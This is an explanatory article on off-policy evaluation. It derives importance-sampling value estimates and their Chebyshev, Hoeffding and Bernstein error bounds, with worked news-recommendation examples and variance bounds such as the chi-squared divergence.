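# Error bounds and sample sizes for importance-sampled estimates of policy value

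## What is an importance-sampled value estimate, and what does an error bound promise?

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would do, using records of decisions made by another rule. People use it when trying the new rule would be costly or unethical. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems as examples. The usual alternative is a live experiment, in which a random share of users gets the new rule. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertisements on Bing's result pages, says that such an experiment requires a complete implementation of the change and typically takes a couple of months. Importance sampling, the simplest off-policy method, needs only a log of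 past decisions made partly at random. It multiplies each logged reward by a weight and takes the average. An error bound is a theorem that limits how far this average can be from the new rule's true value.

### One log, two policies

Take a news site that shows one article to each visitor, the running example of Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *A Multiworld Testing Decision Service*. On every visit the site learns something about the visitor (the context, x), shows an article (the action, a) and records whether the visitor clicked (the reward, r, which is 1 or 0). A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. A deterministic policy always picks one action. The policy that ran while the site collected its records is the logging policy, μ, and the log consists of n records, each holding x, a, r and the probability μ(a|x) with which the site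 chose that action. The value V(π) is the average reward per visit that a policy would earn if it made the decisions:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \pi(a|x)\, \bar r(x,a)$$

Here P(x) is the share of visits with context x, and r̄(x, a) is the average reward of action a in that context.

Evaluation is difficult because the site has no record of whether a visitor would have clicked on an article it did not show. Image classifiers are easier to test because a picture's correct label doesn't depend on the classifier's answer, so one labelled collection can score any classifier. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) starts from this contrast.

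In an invented example, half of a site's visitors are adults and half are teenagers, and the site has two articles, one on politics and one on sport. Adults click on politics 60% of the time and on sport 20%; teenagers click on politics 10% of the time and on sport 30%. The site has been showing each visitor politics with probability 0.8 and sport with probability 0.2. A proposed new policy would show politics to adults and sport to teenagers, and its value is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The plain average of clicks in a long log comes out near 0.33, the old policy's value, so it underestimates the value of the new one.

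Averaging only the records in which the site did what the editor proposes also gives a wrong estimate, 0.54. The old policy showed politics to an adult four times as often as it showed sport to a teenager, so the matching records contain four adults for every teenager. If the old policy had chosen uniformly at random, the matching records would have the right mix. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) relied on this in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, using data from Yahoo!, where for ten days in November 2009 some visitors to the front page saw articles picked at random from a pool of about 20. Only about one in twenty of the some 40 million logged events could count towards any given policy.

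Bottou and colleagues describe a well-known medical example of the same distortion, a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Weighting the success rates for each stone size by its share of all 700 patients reverses the ranking, giving 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

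### The weighted average

The importance-sampling estimate makes this correction record by record. The importance weight of a record is w = π(a|x) / μ(a|x), the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

This method is also called inverse propensity scoring (IPS). For a deterministic policy, the weight is 1/μ(a|x) if the logged action matches the policy's choice and 0 otherwise. Here is the calculation for the editor's proposal on a log of six visits.

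| Visitor | Article shown | r | Old probability | New probability | w | w × r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | politics | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| adult | politics | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| teenager | politics | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| teenager | sport | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| adult | politics | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| teenager | politics | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.5, and dividing by six gives an estimate of 1.25. That is impossible as a true value, since no policy can get more than one click per visit. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all the logs the site might have collected equals V(π).

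$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}[w\,r] &= \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \mu(a|x)\, \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)}\, \bar r(x,a) \\ &= \sum_x P(x) \sum_a \pi(a|x)\, \bar r(x,a) \\ &= V(\pi) \end{aligned}$$

The logging policy takes an action with probability μ(a|x) and the weight divides by μ(a|x), so this factor cancels in the expectation. An average of n such terms has the same expectation as a single term. In the example, adults who see politics contribute 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.30 and teenagers who see sport contribute 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15, for a total of 0.45. The argument doesn't need a model of why people click.

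The idea comes from survey statistics, where a respondent who had a one-in-fifty chance of being picked stands for fifty people. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) traces the estimator back at least to *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952), which treats samples whose members had unequal chances of selection. According to the historical review *Sample survey theory and methods*, Narain had proposed the same estimator a year earlier.

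### Actions the old policy never took

The cancellation in the proof works only where μ(a|x) is positive. Survey statisticians have the same condition. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) states that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is unbiased if every unit has a positive chance of entering the sample.

No method that uses only the log can avoid this problem. Suppose the old policy always shows politics and the new one always shows sport. Every weight is 0, so the estimate is 0 however long the log is. The possible logs and their probabilities are the same whether every visitor would click on sport or nobody would, so a method that uses only the log cannot tell the two cases apart. The new policy's value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least one half in one of them.

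A gap in the logged data that affects only some users removes only their contribution from the estimate. If the site had never shown sport to teenagers but had otherwise behaved as before, the estimate for the editor's policy would converge to 0.30, missing the teenagers' 0.15, and nothing in the result would reveal the error. Agarwal and Kakade state the general rule that when two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of contexts, a bias of about that fraction is unavoidable.

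The two policies must therefore overlap, meaning that in any situation where the new policy might take an action, the old one must have had a positive probability of taking it. If the new policy is deterministic and differs from the old one, the old one must have been random. Any positive probability satisfies this condition in theory, but a small one may not be enough in practice. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states a stricter requirement, that the old policy must have explored an action sufficiently before anyone can evaluate policies that use it.

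### Right on average, wrong this week

The six-visit log shows why. About one in six logs of that length contains a teenager who saw sport and clicked, and the estimate from any such log is at least 0.83. Estimates from the other logs average 0.31. The average over all logs of that length is 0.45, consistent with the proof, but the site has only one log.

Smaller probabilities make this much worse. A common way to log is to show the usual article on 90% of visits and pick at random from the whole list on the rest. With ten articles, each unusual one appears with probability 0.01, so a click on it is multiplied by 100. Suppose a new policy always shows one of these unusual articles and every visitor would click on it, so that the true value is 1. In a log of 100 visits, the article never appears with probability 37%, and the estimate is 0. It appears once with probability 37%, and the estimate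 is correct. It appears at least twice with probability 26%, and the estimate is 2 or more. The estimate is unbiased, but it is off by at least 1 in 63% of logs.

Douglas and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 items to recommend and a target policy that spreads its choices evenly over the ten best. If the logging policy picks items uniformly, a record matches one of the ten with probability 1/1,000 and carries a weight of 1,000. A log of 1,000 records holds one match on average, and a click on it adds 1 to the estimate, which is why their estimates cluster at zero and one. A logging policy limited to ten promising items gave the same accuracy with 1,000 records as the uniform policy gave with 100,000. The limited policy risks bias, though, because it never shows the other 9,990 items, and if one of the ten best is among them, its clicks go uncounted. How widely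 the estimates scatter depends on the variance of the weighted rewards, which is covered in its own section.

### What ε and δ mean

Unbiasedness is a statement about the average over all possible logs. An error bound is a statement about how many of those logs mislead. It takes the form

$$\Pr\big(\,|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon\,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

or in words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value. The number ε is the target error and δ is the failure probability.

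The policy is fixed, and its value V(π) is a fixed but unknown number. The log is random because it depends on which visitors came, which articles the site's random draw picked for them, and who clicked. If the same week could be repeated many times, then with δ = 0.05 the estimate would be more than ε from V(π) in at most 5% of those weeks. Seldin (2025) notes in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* that the probability is over the sample average, not the true mean, although people often write such bounds as if it were the other way round. We can't tell from the bound whether the estimate from the week the site actually had is within ε.

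The size of the log ties ε and δ together. For a plain average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1, such as the site would get by running the new policy live, Seldin uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, to obtain

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Any two of the error ε, the failure probability δ and the number of visits determine the third. An error of 0.05 with δ = 0.05 takes 738 visits. Cutting δ to 0.01 raises this only to 1,060, while halving ε and keeping δ at 0.05 raises it to 2,952. Reducing the error therefore takes many more visits than raising the confidence, and this is also true of the bounds for weighted rewards. But weighted rewards can be as large as 100 instead of 1, so their bounds are much looser for the same number of visits.

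All of this applies to one policy chosen without looking at the log. Usually there are several candidates, and we want to pick the best. Seldin compares this to having many archers shoot once each and sending the one with the best shot to a competition. If enough of them are poor archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be sent. In the six visits above, "sport for everyone" scores 0.83 and "politics for everyone" scores 0.42, but their true values are 0.25 and 0.35, so choosing the higher score would pick the worse policy.

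An estimate that is unbiased for each policy separately is therefore no longer unbiased for the policy that came out on top. The remedy is to demand more of the bound. Write Π for the candidate class, the finite list of policies under consideration, and require that

$$\Pr\big(\,|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi\,\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If every estimate on the list is within ε of its policy's true value, so is the estimate for the policy the site chose, however it made the choice. A guarantee for the whole list needs more data than a guarantee for one policy, though far less than one might expect.

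### Assumptions from here on

The bounds in the following sections rest on five assumptions.

1. The records are independent, and they all come from one fixed distribution of contexts and rewards under one fixed logging policy. Real logs strain this; at Yahoo! editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour. If visitors' tastes drift, then, as Agarwal and Kakade note, the estimate describes how the policy would have done during the logging period and may not predict how it will do next.
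2. Rewards lie in [0, 1]. Clicks do so already, and dividing by a known maximum brings other non-negative rewards into the range.
3. The log holds the true probability with which the logging policy chose each action. The kidney-stone doctors fail this test, since they used their judgement and no dice, and some cause other than stone size may still distort the corrected figures. Automated systems fail it too: Agarwal, Bird and colleagues have seen later business rules override the chosen action and the log record the replacement.
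4. The logging policy gives every action a positive probability in every context. The smallest of these probabilities is p_min, so no weight exceeds 1/p_min. For a single known policy it would be enough to cover the actions which that policy takes, but full coverage lets the same log serve any candidate.
5. Whoever draws up the candidate class fixes it before examining the log. An editor who reads the six records first and then writes a policy to fit the clicks has in effect searched through many more policies than the one on paper, and the bound has to pay for all of them.

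## How does Bernstein's inequality bound the error for one policy?

For a single policy fixed in advance, each of the n records in the log gives an independent number Z = w × r, and the importance-sampling estimate is the average of these numbers. Each Z lies between 0 and b = 1/p_min, the largest possible weight. It has mean V(π) and variance σ², the average squared distance from that mean. Because the records are independent, the variance of the estimate is σ²/n. This section treats σ² as known, and the next section proves that it never exceeds 1/p_min.

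### Chebyshev's inequality

The simplest bound uses only the variance. It starts from Markov's inequality: if a quantity X is never negative, then Pr(X ≥ c) ≤ E[X]/c for any positive c. If X reached c more often than that, those occasions alone would push its average above E[X]. Take X to be the squared error of the estimate, whose average is σ²/n, and Chebyshev's inequality follows:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

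Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives an error of at most σ/√(nδ), with probability at least 1 − δ. For a fixed error bound, the number of logged records n must grow in proportion to 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes ten times as many records.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that σ/√(nδ) is essentially the best possible bound for a plain average if the variance is all one knows. For example, suppose each record is a large number M with probability δ/n and 0 otherwise. The variance is then about M²δ/n. About a fraction δ of all logs contain one record equal to M, which shifts the average by M/n, or σ/√(nδ). With σ² = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, M must be about 1,400. But if p_min is 0.1, no weighted reward can be larger than 10, so this case cannot occur. A bound that also uses b should therefore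 do better.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses b and leaves out the variance. Agarwal and Kakade apply it to importance-sampling estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the bound for a live experiment multiplied by b, so extra confidence increases the required sample size by the same factor as it did there. Moving from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.005 requires a log only 62% longer, whereas Chebyshev's inequality requires one ten times as long.

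The weakness of Hoeffding's bound is its factor b. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the bound as calibrated to the worst distribution over the known range. For numbers between 0 and b, the worst case is half of them at 0 and half at b, which gives a variance of b²/4. Weighted rewards can't be distributed this way when b is large, because their mean is at most 1 and so values near b must be rare. Agarwal and Kakade call the bound remarkably crude because it is the same for a policy that always takes actions the logging policy rarely took as for one that takes such actions only occasionally and otherwise agrees with the logging policy.

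### Deriving Bernstein's inequality

Bernstein's inequality uses both b and σ². Let D = Z − V(π) be the deviation of one record, which has mean 0 and variance σ² and is at most b. We first consider the logs in which the estimate is too high by at least ε.

**Markov's inequality, applied to an exponential.** Chebyshev's proof squares the error. This one multiplies the total deviation of the n records by a positive number λ, to be chosen later, and takes the exponential:

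$$\Pr\big(\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) \ge \varepsilon\big) = \Pr\big(e^{\lambda \sum D_i} \ge e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}\big) \le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D}]\big)^n$$

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because the records are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages. This produces an n-th power and makes the final bound shrink exponentially in n, whereas Chebyshev's shrinks only as 1/n.

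**The exponential moment.** The quantity E[e^{λD}] needs an upper bound that contains σ². The series for the exponential is e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …, and its k-th denominator, k!, is at least 2 × 3^(k−2) from k = 2 on. For x between 0 and 3, everything after 1 + x is therefore at most

$$\frac{x^2}{2}\Big(1 + \frac{x}{3} + \frac{x^2}{9} + \dots\Big) = \frac{x^2}{2(1 - x/3)}$$

For negative x the simpler bound 1 + x + x²/2 already holds. Now put x = λD. Since D ≤ b, any λ below 3/b gives

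$$e^{\lambda D} \le 1 + \lambda D + \frac{\lambda^2 D^2}{2(1 - \lambda b/3)}$$

On averaging, the term λD vanishes, because D has mean 0, and D² becomes σ². Since 1 + y ≤ e^y,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda D}] \le \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2(1-\lambda b/3)}\right)$$

Seldin proves this lemma in the same way. The standard proof of Hoeffding's inequality differs only at this step, where it uses the bound exp(λ²b²/8), which doesn't involve σ².

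**The choice of λ.** Putting the two steps together,

$$\Pr\big(\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \exp\!\left(-n\Big[\lambda\varepsilon - \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2(1-\lambda b/3)}\Big]\right)$$

This holds for every λ between 0 and 3/b, so we can pick one that makes the bracket large. Kakade, in *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds*, takes λ = ε/(σ² + bε/3). Then 1 − λb/3 equals σ²/(σ² + bε/3), and the subtracted term and the bracket both equal λε/2. This λ depends only on ε, σ² and b, so we can choose it without seeing the log.

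Logs in which the estimate is too low need the same argument for −D. This is at most V(π), hence at most 1, so it certainly doesn't exceed b. Adding the two probabilities gives the tail form of Bernstein's inequality:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2 + 2b\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

### From a probability to an interval

More often we fix δ and want to know the error. Allow δ/2 for each direction and write L = ln(2/δ). The probability bound above equals δ/2 when n times the bracket equals L, and solving that equation for ε gives

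$$\varepsilon = \frac{L}{n\lambda} + \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2(1 - \lambda b/3)}$$

Now look for the λ that makes this error smallest. A substitution helps: write 1/λ as b/3 + s, with s any positive number. Then λ/(1 − λb/3) is just 1/s, and

$$\varepsilon = \frac{bL}{3n} + \frac{sL}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2s}$$

Only the last two terms depend on s. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at s = σ√(n/(2L)). Their sum is then σ√(2L/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

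$$|\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{b\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}$$

Many texts print 2b/3 in the last term where this has b/3. They start from the tail form, set it equal to δ and solve a quadratic equation for ε:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{bL}{3n} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{bL}{3n}\Big)^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2 L}{n}}$$

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so splitting the root adds a second bL/(3n), for a total of 2bL/(3n). Kakade does this, as does *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021), and Agarwal and Kakade also state the inequality with 2/3. Both versions are correct, but the one with 2b/3 is looser because Kakade's λ is convenient but not optimal, and splitting the root loosens the bound a little more.

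Maurer and Pontil (2009) give the smaller constant in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, but they derive it from Bennett's inequality, a close relative of Bernstein's. Bennett's is slightly sharper but harder to solve for ε. In the example below, the two errors differ by less than 0.0001.

### One log, three bounds

Suppose the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least 0.1, so that b = 10, and the log has 10,000 records. Let σ² = 10, which need not be the exact variance. Bernstein's bound grows with σ², so any upper limit on the variance gives a valid result.

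For δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.689. The variance term is √(2 × 10 × 3.689/10,000) = 0.0859 and the range term is 10 × 3.689/30,000 = 0.0012, so Bernstein's bound is 0.087. With 2b/3 instead of b/3 in the range term, it would be 0.088. Hoeffding's bound is 10 × √(3.689/20,000) = 0.136. The table adds Chebyshev's bound and two smaller failure probabilities. Its last column gives each inequality's upper bound on the probability of an error of 0.1 or more.

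| Bound | Error at δ = 0.05 | Error at δ = 0.01 | Error at δ = 0.001 | Probability of an error of 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.141 | 0.316 | 1.000 | at most 10% |
| Hoeffding | 0.136 | 0.163 | 0.195 | at most 27% |
| Bernstein | 0.087 | 0.105 | 0.126 | at most 1.6% |

If the estimate were 0.45, Bernstein's inequality would put the policy's value between about 0.36 and 0.54. For a live experiment that ran the policy on the same number of visits, 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the error by 0.014, so the interval from old records is about six times as wide here.

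The Chebyshev column's bounds at δ = 0.001 are useless because every policy value already lies between 0 and 1. This matters because a guarantee for many policies at once requires a very small δ for each one.

The gap between Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds widens as actions become rarer. If p_min is 0.01 and σ² is 100, the error bound for the same log is 0.284 by Bernstein's inequality and 1.36 by Hoeffding's. *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits* (2025) reports a similar gain for bounds that cover policies chosen after looking at the log. Replacing the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for certain dependent records, with Bernstein's improves how those bounds depend on the smallest logging probability.

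### What the two terms measure

The variance term accounts for the random scatter of an average. The standard deviation of the estimate is σ/√n, or 0.032 in the example, and the variance term at δ = 0.05 is 2.72 times that, or 0.087. By the central limit theorem, the error of an estimate from a very long log approximately follows a bell curve, for which 1.96 standard deviations, or 0.062, would be enough. But the theorem describes a limit and gives no guarantee for a log of 10,000 records. Bernstein's inequality holds at every n, which accounts for part of the extra width.

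Replacing σ² in the variance term with its worst-case value, b²/4, gives Hoeffding's bound. For long logs, Bernstein's interval is therefore about 2σ/b times as wide as Hoeffding's, as Maurer and Pontil note for the case b = 1. Hoeffding's interval is narrower only if σ is close to b/2 or the log is tiny. In the example, the ratio 2σ/b is 0.63, and Bernstein's interval is narrower once the log has at least seven records.

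*Bernstein's Inequality* (2023) links the variance term to the central limit theorem and the range term to the rare large values that bounded quantities can still take. One record of the maximum size b moves the average by b/n. At δ = 0.05, the range term is 1.23 times b/n, so it is roughly the error that one such record could cause.

The two terms are equal when

$$n = \frac{b^2\ln(2/\delta)}{18\,\sigma^2}$$

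and at that point each of them equals 6σ²/b. In the worked example the crossing comes after two records, when the bound is about 12 and says nothing. Whenever σ² is about as large as b, the range term has faded long before the bound becomes useful.

The range term can be larger than the variance term when a policy rarely departs from the old one. Suppose a site's new policy behaves exactly as the old one on 99.9% of visits. On the other 0.1%, it always shows an article that the old policy showed with probability 0.01, and 5% of visitors click whichever article they see. Then b is 100 and σ² is only about 0.052, nearly all of it from ordinary clicks with a weight of 1. The range term is larger until the log has about 39,000 records. With 10,000 records, the variance term is 0.006, the range term is 0.012 and the total is 0.0185. Hoeffding's bound for the same log is again 1.36.

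This large range term applies only to overestimates. As derived above, an estimate can't fall short of the true value by more than 1 on any single record, so the range term for underestimates uses 1 in place of b. In the example, the error bound is 0.0185 for overestimates but only 0.0063 for underestimates. Someone who wants to certify that a new policy is good enough to launch needs protection against overestimates, so the larger bound applies.

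### Which variance goes into the formula

σ² is the variance of one weighted reward, and the division by n in the bound turns it into the variance of the average. The 2019 lecture notes by Agarwal and Kakade get this wrong in their sharper bound for importance sampling. They first define the variance of the whole estimate, which already contains the factor 1/n. Then the bound divides that variance by n again. Their general statement of Bernstein's inequality, one step earlier, is correct, and so is their remark that the leading term should scale as the square root of the estimate's variance.

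Because of this slip, the printed formula gives an error bound of 0.0033 in the worked example, about 26 times too small. If σ² is 10, that bound is roughly a tenth of the estimate's standard deviation, so the estimate would fall within 0.0033 of the true value for only about 10% of logs, instead of the intended 95%.

*Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this mistake by defining σ² as the average of the variances of the single records, which also covers records whose variances differ. In any correctly printed version of the bound, making the log four times as long should halve the variance term. In the faulty formula, the term falls to a quarter if the estimate's variance is recalculated for the longer log.

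## How large is the variance, and what bounds it?

For the news editor's proposal (politics for adults, sport for teenagers), the variance of one weighted reward, σ², is 0.9225. We can calculate it because the example gives every click rate. If the site ran the policy live, the clicks would have a variance of 0.2475 per visit, so the log needs about 3.7 times as many visits as a live trial to give an average with the same variance. On a real site nobody knows the click rates in advance, so we have to use an upper bound on σ² in Bernstein's inequality.

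### Where the variance comes from

The law of total variance separates the effects of the visitor, the random draw and the click. Under this law, the variance of a quantity equals the average variance that remains once certain facts are fixed, plus the variance of the quantity's average given those facts.

Fix the context x and the action a. The weight is then a constant, and only the reward varies, with mean r̄(x, a) and some variance s²(x, a). Multiplying by w multiplies the variance by w², which gives the formula that Agarwal and Kakade prove in the same way:

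$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[w^2 s^2(x,a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(w\,\bar r(x,a)\big)$$

Both terms refer to records drawn under the logging policy. The term with s² is the reward noise. A click with probability r̄ has variance r̄(1 − r̄), which is 0.24 for adults who see politics and 0.21 for teenagers who see sport. The reward noise in the editor's example is therefore 0.5 × 1.25 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 5 × 0.21 = 0.675.

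The remaining variance, 0.2475, would be there even if clicks were perfectly predictable, because the weights and the visitors still vary. Fixing only x splits it again:

$$\mathrm{Var}(w\,\bar r) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}(w\,\bar r \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(V(\pi|x)\big)$$

Here V(π|x) is the average reward of the new policy in context x. The two pieces are the action term and the context term. For a teenager, w × r̄ is 1.5 if the log's random draw picked sport (probability 0.2) and 0 if it picked politics, so its variance is 0.36. For an adult the variance is 0.09, so the action term is 0.225. The context term is only 0.0225 and comes from the difference in click rates between adults (0.6) and teenagers (0.3). A live experiment also has the context term, since its result depends on who happens to visit.

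### Four upper bounds

Let S be the average of w² under the logging policy, the second moment of the weights. Then

$$\sigma^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[w^2r^2] \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma^2 \le V(\pi)\Big(\frac{1}{p_{\min}} - V(\pi)\Big)$$

Each step has a one-line proof.

- **σ² ≤ E[w²r²].** A variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, here V(π)², and leaving out the subtraction can only make the result larger.
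- **E[w²r²] ≤ S.** Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so r² ≤ 1.
- **S ≤ 1/p_min.** Multiplying by w turns an average under the logging policy into an average under the new policy, so E_μ[w × w] = E_π[w], and no weight exceeds 1/p_min.
- **σ² ≤ V(π)(1/p_min − V(π)).** With b = 1/p_min, a weighted reward Z lies between 0 and b, so Z² ≤ bZ. Averaging gives E[Z²] ≤ bV(π), and subtracting V(π)² gives the bound.

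| Upper bound on σ² | What we must know | Value for the editor's policy |
|---|---|---|
| E[w²r²] | both policies, the mix of contexts, the average squared reward of each action | 1.125 |
| V(π)(1/p_min − V(π)) | p_min and an upper limit on V(π) | 2.05 |
| S | both policies and the mix of contexts | 3.125 |
| 1/p_min | p_min | 5 |

We don't need to know V(π), the quantity we want to estimate, to use the bound that contains it, because any safe upper limit on V(π) will do. With at least two actions, p_min is at most 1/2, so the bound increases with V(π) up to V(π) = 1. If p_min = 0.01, for example, a publisher that has never seen a click rate above 5% can use 0.05 × (100 − 0.05), or about 5, instead of the plain bound of 100.

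The site can compute S without any information about rewards. For each visitor, it sums π(a|x)²/μ(a|x) over actions, then averages over visitors, who can come from any representative traffic record. A cap on the click rates helps here as well. If no action has a mean reward above u in any context, then E[w²r²] ≤ uS, because r² ≤ r. For the policy from the previous section that departs from the old one on 0.1% of visits, at a site where 5% of visitors click, S is 1.10 and the cap gives a bound of 0.055, while the true variance is 0.052. The bound with V(π) gives 5 for the same policy, because it does not account for how rarely the large weights occur.

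The last step of the chain gives 1/p_min rather than 1/p_min², even though S averages the squared weight and a weight can reach 1/p_min, because large weights are rare. An action that the log takes with probability 0.01 can have a squared weight of 10,000, but it occurs on only one visit in a hundred, so it contributes at most 100 to S. The bound 1/p_min is also nearly the best possible. If a policy always takes such an action and every visitor clicks, Z is 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 99, compared with a bound of 100.

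Setting V(π) to 1 turns the fourth bound into 1/p_min − 1, which holds for every policy when there are at least two actions. Subtracting the 1 matters for logs with very few actions. Hoeffding's inequality amounts to using b²/4 as the variance, where b = 1/p_min, and b²/4 is smaller than b whenever b is below 4. So when p_min is above about 1/4, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller error than Bernstein's with the crude variance bound 1/p_min. Suppose the site shows two articles with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and has 10,000 records and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's error is 0.0340, while Bernstein's is 0.0433 with the variance bound 1/p_min = 2.5 and 0.0336 with 1/p_min − 1 = 1.5. With the smaller bound, Bernstein's variance term never exceeds Hoeffding's error, because b²/4 − (b − 1) = (b − 2)²/4 is never negative.

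### S as a distance between policies

Weights average 1 under the logging policy, so their variance is S − 1. Statisticians call this number the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

$$S = 1 + \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu), \qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w-1)^2\big]$$

*RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, proves the identity for its own importance ratios. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) uses the same S but calls it an exponentiated Rényi divergence. S equals 1 if the policies agree in every context that occurs, and it grows as the new policy moves probability towards actions the old one rarely took.

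A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as n/S. With the editor's S of 3.125, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 3,200. One can estimate it from a log alone as (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 2.6 visits for the six-visit log in the first section. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, bound the average squared error by 4S/n for any quantity between −1 and 1. The constant 4 doesn't carry over to our estimate, because theirs divides by the sum of the weights instead of n.

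For a deterministic policy, S is simply the average over contexts of one over the probability that the log gave to the policy's choice:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\mu(\pi(x)\,|\,x)}\right]$$

If the log chose uniformly among A actions, each had probability 1/A, and S equals A for any deterministic policy. On the Yahoo! logs, with about 20 articles in the pool, S is therefore about 20. A policy that randomises has a smaller S under uniform logging because it spreads its probability over several actions. For the ten-item target policy in the simulation by Douglas and colleagues, S is 1,000, a tenth of its value for a deterministic policy.

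A closely related number is the policy coverage ratio of Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)}\Big]$$

S has π(a|x)² where C has π(a|x). A probability is never smaller than its square, so S ≤ C(π), with equality exactly when the policy is deterministic, and C(π) is at most 1/p_min. C is therefore a valid bound on σ², but it can be loose for policies that randomise. C isn't necessarily smallest when the two policies are equal, although Gabbianelli and colleagues describe it that way. With two articles logged at 0.8 and 0.2, the logging policy itself has C = 2, while "always politics" has C = 1.25. In general, C(μ) is the number of actions, whereas S(μ) is 1, the minimum of S, as it should be for a measure of distance.

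They also use a version that multiplies each term by its mean reward, which they point out is much smaller for recommendation systems, where even the best click rates are near zero. It is smaller still if the old policy showed the better articles more often, because the large weights then fall on records with low click rates. The editor's example has this pattern, with E[w²r²] at 1.125, below the product of V(π) and S, which is 1.41.

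### One rare context

The bound 1/p_min depends on the smallest probability in the log, however rarely it occurs. Suppose a site has ten articles and shows each with probability 0.1, so that p_min = 0.1 and S = 10 for any deterministic policy. If the site then adds a rule that applies to one visitor in 10,000, under which the article that the new policy would choose appears with probability 0.001, the bound rises from 10 to 1,000.

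The largest weight and the bound 1/p_min both rise from 10 to 1,000, but S becomes only 0.9999 × 10 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 10.1. Each context adds to S its share of visits divided by the probability of the policy's choice there, so a tiny probability increases S only slightly if the context is rare enough.

With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality gave an error bound of 0.087 before the site added the rule. With the rule, it gives 0.98 using the variance bound 1/p_min and 0.21 using S. The range term accounts for 0.12 of that 0.21 because the unusual visitor might see the 0.001 article, though the chance that the log contains any such record is 0.1%. With 100,000 records, the bound using S is 0.040, still well above the 0.027 without the rule. Capping the weight, which a later section covers, is attractive because this kind of visitor contributes at most 0.0001 to the policy's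 value.

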